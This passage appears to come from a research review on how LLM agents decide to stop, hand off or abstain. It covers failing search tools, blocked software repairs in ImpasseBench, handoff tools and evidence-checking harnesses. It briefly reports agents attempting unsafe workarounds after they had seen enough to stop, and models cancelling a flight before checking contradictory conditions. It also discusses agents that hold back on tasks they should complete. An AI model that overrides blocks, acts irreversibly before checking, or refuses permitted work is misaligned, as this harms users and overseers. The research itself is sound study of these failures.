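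Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. For three of the four open models, the harness could avoid nearly all these calls by searching the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismissed the last result. This kept the success rate within one percentage point of the original rule's. The phrase search didn't suit Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom assessed results in its written reasoning.

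The pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task. It also held when the tool returned paragraphs on the right topic that didn't contain the answer. These were harder to dismiss, but after judging results useless five times, the unaided models still answered at most 23% of questions.

However, all the failures were artificial, and most tests used open models far smaller than today's leading ones. The rule also stops the agent too soon if a tool recovers late. When the first five results failed and the sixth would have been good, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20%. The researchers had chosen the number five using tools that recovered after at most three failures.

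### How many failures are enough

How many failures an agent should accept before it stops trying a tool depends on how likely the tool is to be permanently broken and on the resources another try uses. Suppose a search tool has a 50% chance of being permanently broken. If it works, each search has a 50% chance of finding the missing fact. The agent has a 15% chance of being right if it answers from memory and a 60% chance if it finds the fact.

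After n useless results in a row, the chance that the tool works is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The chance that the next search finds the fact is half that, and finding it raises the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points.

| Useless results in a row | Chance that the tool works | Expected gain from another search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.075 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.025 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.013 |
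| 5 | 3% | 0.007 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and each search subtracts 0.05, the agent should give up after two useless results. If each search subtracts 0.01, it should give up after five. A useful result shows that the tool works, so the agent should count only the useless results since the last useful one.

The calculation also shows that "hopeless" is a matter of degree. After two failures there is still a one-in-five chance that the tool works, so an agent that stops then will sometimes abandon a question it could have answered.

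An agent can more easily abandon a failing tool when it has another to use. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a slower backup search that always worked. When the main tool failed throughout, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on 95% of questions, Qwen3-8B on 73%, Qwen2.5-7B on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%.

### Repairs that need outside help

*Knowing When to Stop*, by Tianyu Chen and colleagues, studies a different kind of hopeless task. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, starts with 102 software repairs that an agent can complete and adds faults that block them. The researchers tested eight model configurations in 19,371 runs, with a limit of 80 steps per run. The twelve faults fall into four groups.

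| Fault | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | the agent can't write to the source folder | try reasonable remedies, then report what help it needs |
| Testing blocked | the agent can't read the test files | save the repair and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | two calls fail and later ones work | try again |
| Nothing to repair | the reported bug is already gone | check and report this |

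Some faults clear on their own, so one error message isn't always enough to justify stopping. For each persistent barrier, Chen and colleagues wrote a rule stating what an agent must have seen before it stops. If the agent can't write to a folder, it must have had an edit denied and either checked who owns the folder or been refused when it tried to change the permissions. If a package is missing, it must also have tried to install it. If the connection to its working environment fails, it must have seen three calls fail in a row, because the temporary version of this fault clears after two.

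Agents facing a persistent barrier had seen enough to stop after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls, and 34.0% of the runs reached the 80-step limit. The agents could have ended their runs honestly at any time by submitting their work and marking it unverified.

In a second set of runs, the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions to use it for persistent problems. The evidence took just as long to appear, but the agents then made only 17.5 further calls, and 6.7% of runs reached the limit. The size of the effect varied greatly between models.

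| Model | Reached the limit without the tool | Reached the limit with the tool | Calls after sufficient evidence, without the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 26% | 66.0 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 14% | 67.9 | −45.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 12% | 59.5 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 1% | 56.2 | −42.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% | 0% | 21.9 | −4.2 |
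| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% | 0% | 14.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 11.1 | −6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 10.5 | −8.9 |

Some agents also attempted unsafe workarounds after they had seen enough to stop, and the tool made this less common.

The option to hand over a task also led to some premature handoffs. On one temporary fault, ten of the 816 runs with the tool ended in a handoff with no repair, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Without the tool, Terra had never reached the limit on a persistent barrier, so the tool's main benefit was about nine fewer calls per blocked run. If temporary faults are much more common than persistent ones, the tool may do Terra more harm than good.

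Qwen3-Coder 30B had the opposite problem and handed over only 20% of the blocked tasks. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a program to the harness to detect combinations of errors that suggested a block. When it found one, it reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and supplied a partly completed handoff form. The agent could ignore both. On 102 tasks from another benchmark, the share of blocked runs with a handoff rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the obstacle so the agent could continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on unblocked tasks stayed about the same.

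A handoff is most useful if the next person can continue the work. Using another model as judge, the researchers rated 74% of the handoff reports on persistent barriers as sufficient. Nearly all described the obstacle and the help required, but about a third didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or tested.

### Judging, deciding and permission to stop

Both studies found that agents continued when the evidence favored stopping, but they defined that evidence differently. Zhang and colleagues used the agents' own judgments, so a failure to recognize useless results can't explain why the agents continued. Chen and colleagues used rules they had written, so an agent that continued in ImpasseBench may have noticed every error without concluding that it needed help.

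Other work has found a similar gap between judging and acting. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when four models needed a tool with when they called one. Need and use didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones, partly because models failed to act on their own judgment of whether they needed the tool. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that should have stopped the run, but no agent used it.

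Permission to stop had very different effects in the two studies. Permission to answer from memory barely changed two of Zhang and colleagues' small models and caused another to answer too soon, whereas the handoff tool reduced the number of runs that reached the limit by four fifths. An error message about a read-only folder identifies the obstacle, while five irrelevant search results only suggest that a tool has failed. Handing off a task also commits the agent to less than giving an answer that may be wrong.

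The studies also tested different models, with only Claude Haiku 4.5 in both, and its results are more alike. Left alone, it almost always ran out of actions with the broken search tool and reached the limit on 90% of the blocked repairs. In both studies, it stopped much more often once it had permission and a reason to stop.

It is less clear that the evidence determined when agents used the handoff tool. They handed over most of the persistently blocked tasks and very few with temporary faults, as they would if they were responding to the evidence. But an agent that hands over any task still unfinished after 30 steps could produce the same pattern, because by then it would usually have finished any repair whose fault had cleared. A time-matched test would compare agents still working at step 30, some facing a persistent barrier and others only a difficult repair.

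### Knowing when not to act

A test that contains only impossible tasks rewards an agent that always gives up. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. But Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have completed and held back on 65.4% of the others, while Opus completed 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. A single success rate would not show this difference, which matters to a user choosing between an agent that acts too readily and one that stops too readily.

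In some pairs, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. When agents wrongly went ahead in these cases, the problem had already appeared in a tool's output 74% of the time. Some agents acted before checking. When asked to cancel a flight and book another under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction.

An agent must also judge when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs for a task and finds that agents rarely ask for it at the right time, even when they have a tool for asking. Rewarding well-chosen questions in training improved a 32-billion-parameter model. *Bench2Robust* (2026) describes an agent that asked for help too soon. When a search for a customer by name and postcode returned a garbled response, the agent immediately transferred the case to a person,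 although it could have searched by email address.

A harness could instead try to predict failure and end a run early. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's confidence partway through a long research task is a poor predictor of whether it will fail, because agents often change their approach. In runs that ended correctly, confidence at the last step was 15 percentage points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run.

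*Divergent Paths* (2026) got better results by training a separate model to predict the outcome from the steps so far. The harness ended a run early only if this model was at least 90% sure of success or failure. This stopped 45% of runs on one benchmark, where the predictions were right 84% of the time, and 37% on another, where they were right 90% of the time. On a third benchmark, of medical cases, the predictions were little better than chance. Ending a run on a prediction alone is therefore riskier than ending it after a decisive error, such as a refused attempt to gain write access.

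### Checking the evidence before the agent may stop

A harness can also check whether an agent has enough evidence to finish. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) lists the facts that a question requires and has a small model compare them with everything the agent has found. The harness stops the search when every fact has a match.

The check corrected two opposite faults. A search agent with 3 billion parameters used its whole budget on 78% to 88% of questions. Using accurate lists of the required facts, Roh and Han cut its searching by 20% to 45%, while the share of correct answers changed by at most about 1.5 percentage points. The reductions were smaller when a model had to work out the list from the question.

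An agent with 7 billion parameters almost never ran out of budget, but on 51% to 79% of questions it stopped before the check had found every fact. When the researchers made it continue on 511 such questions from one benchmark, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 32%. A simple limit on searches could have helped only the smaller agent.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) applies a stricter check to tasks such as looking up figures and adding them. To finish, the agent must link every part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A program then checks that each result exists and concerns the right item and date, and repeats any calculation. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the agent has to continue.

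Liu compared this with an existing controller and with a language model that read the whole record. Some runs began with all the necessary evidence, and others began with some of it missing.

| Who decides whether the agent may finish | Ended without support, evidence missing | Sent back to work, evidence complete | Finished with a supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
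| Language model | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Program that checks each claim | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The program used about 4,700 more tokens per run than the existing controller, which cost a quarter of a cent. It also needs a complete list of what the answer must contain, which is easy to write for a table of figures and much harder for an open-ended report. If a tool returns a wrong figure, the program will accept an answer based on it.

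Like any standard of good enough, the check needs a separate rule for giving up, because a failed check doesn't show whether the agent can still find the missing evidence.
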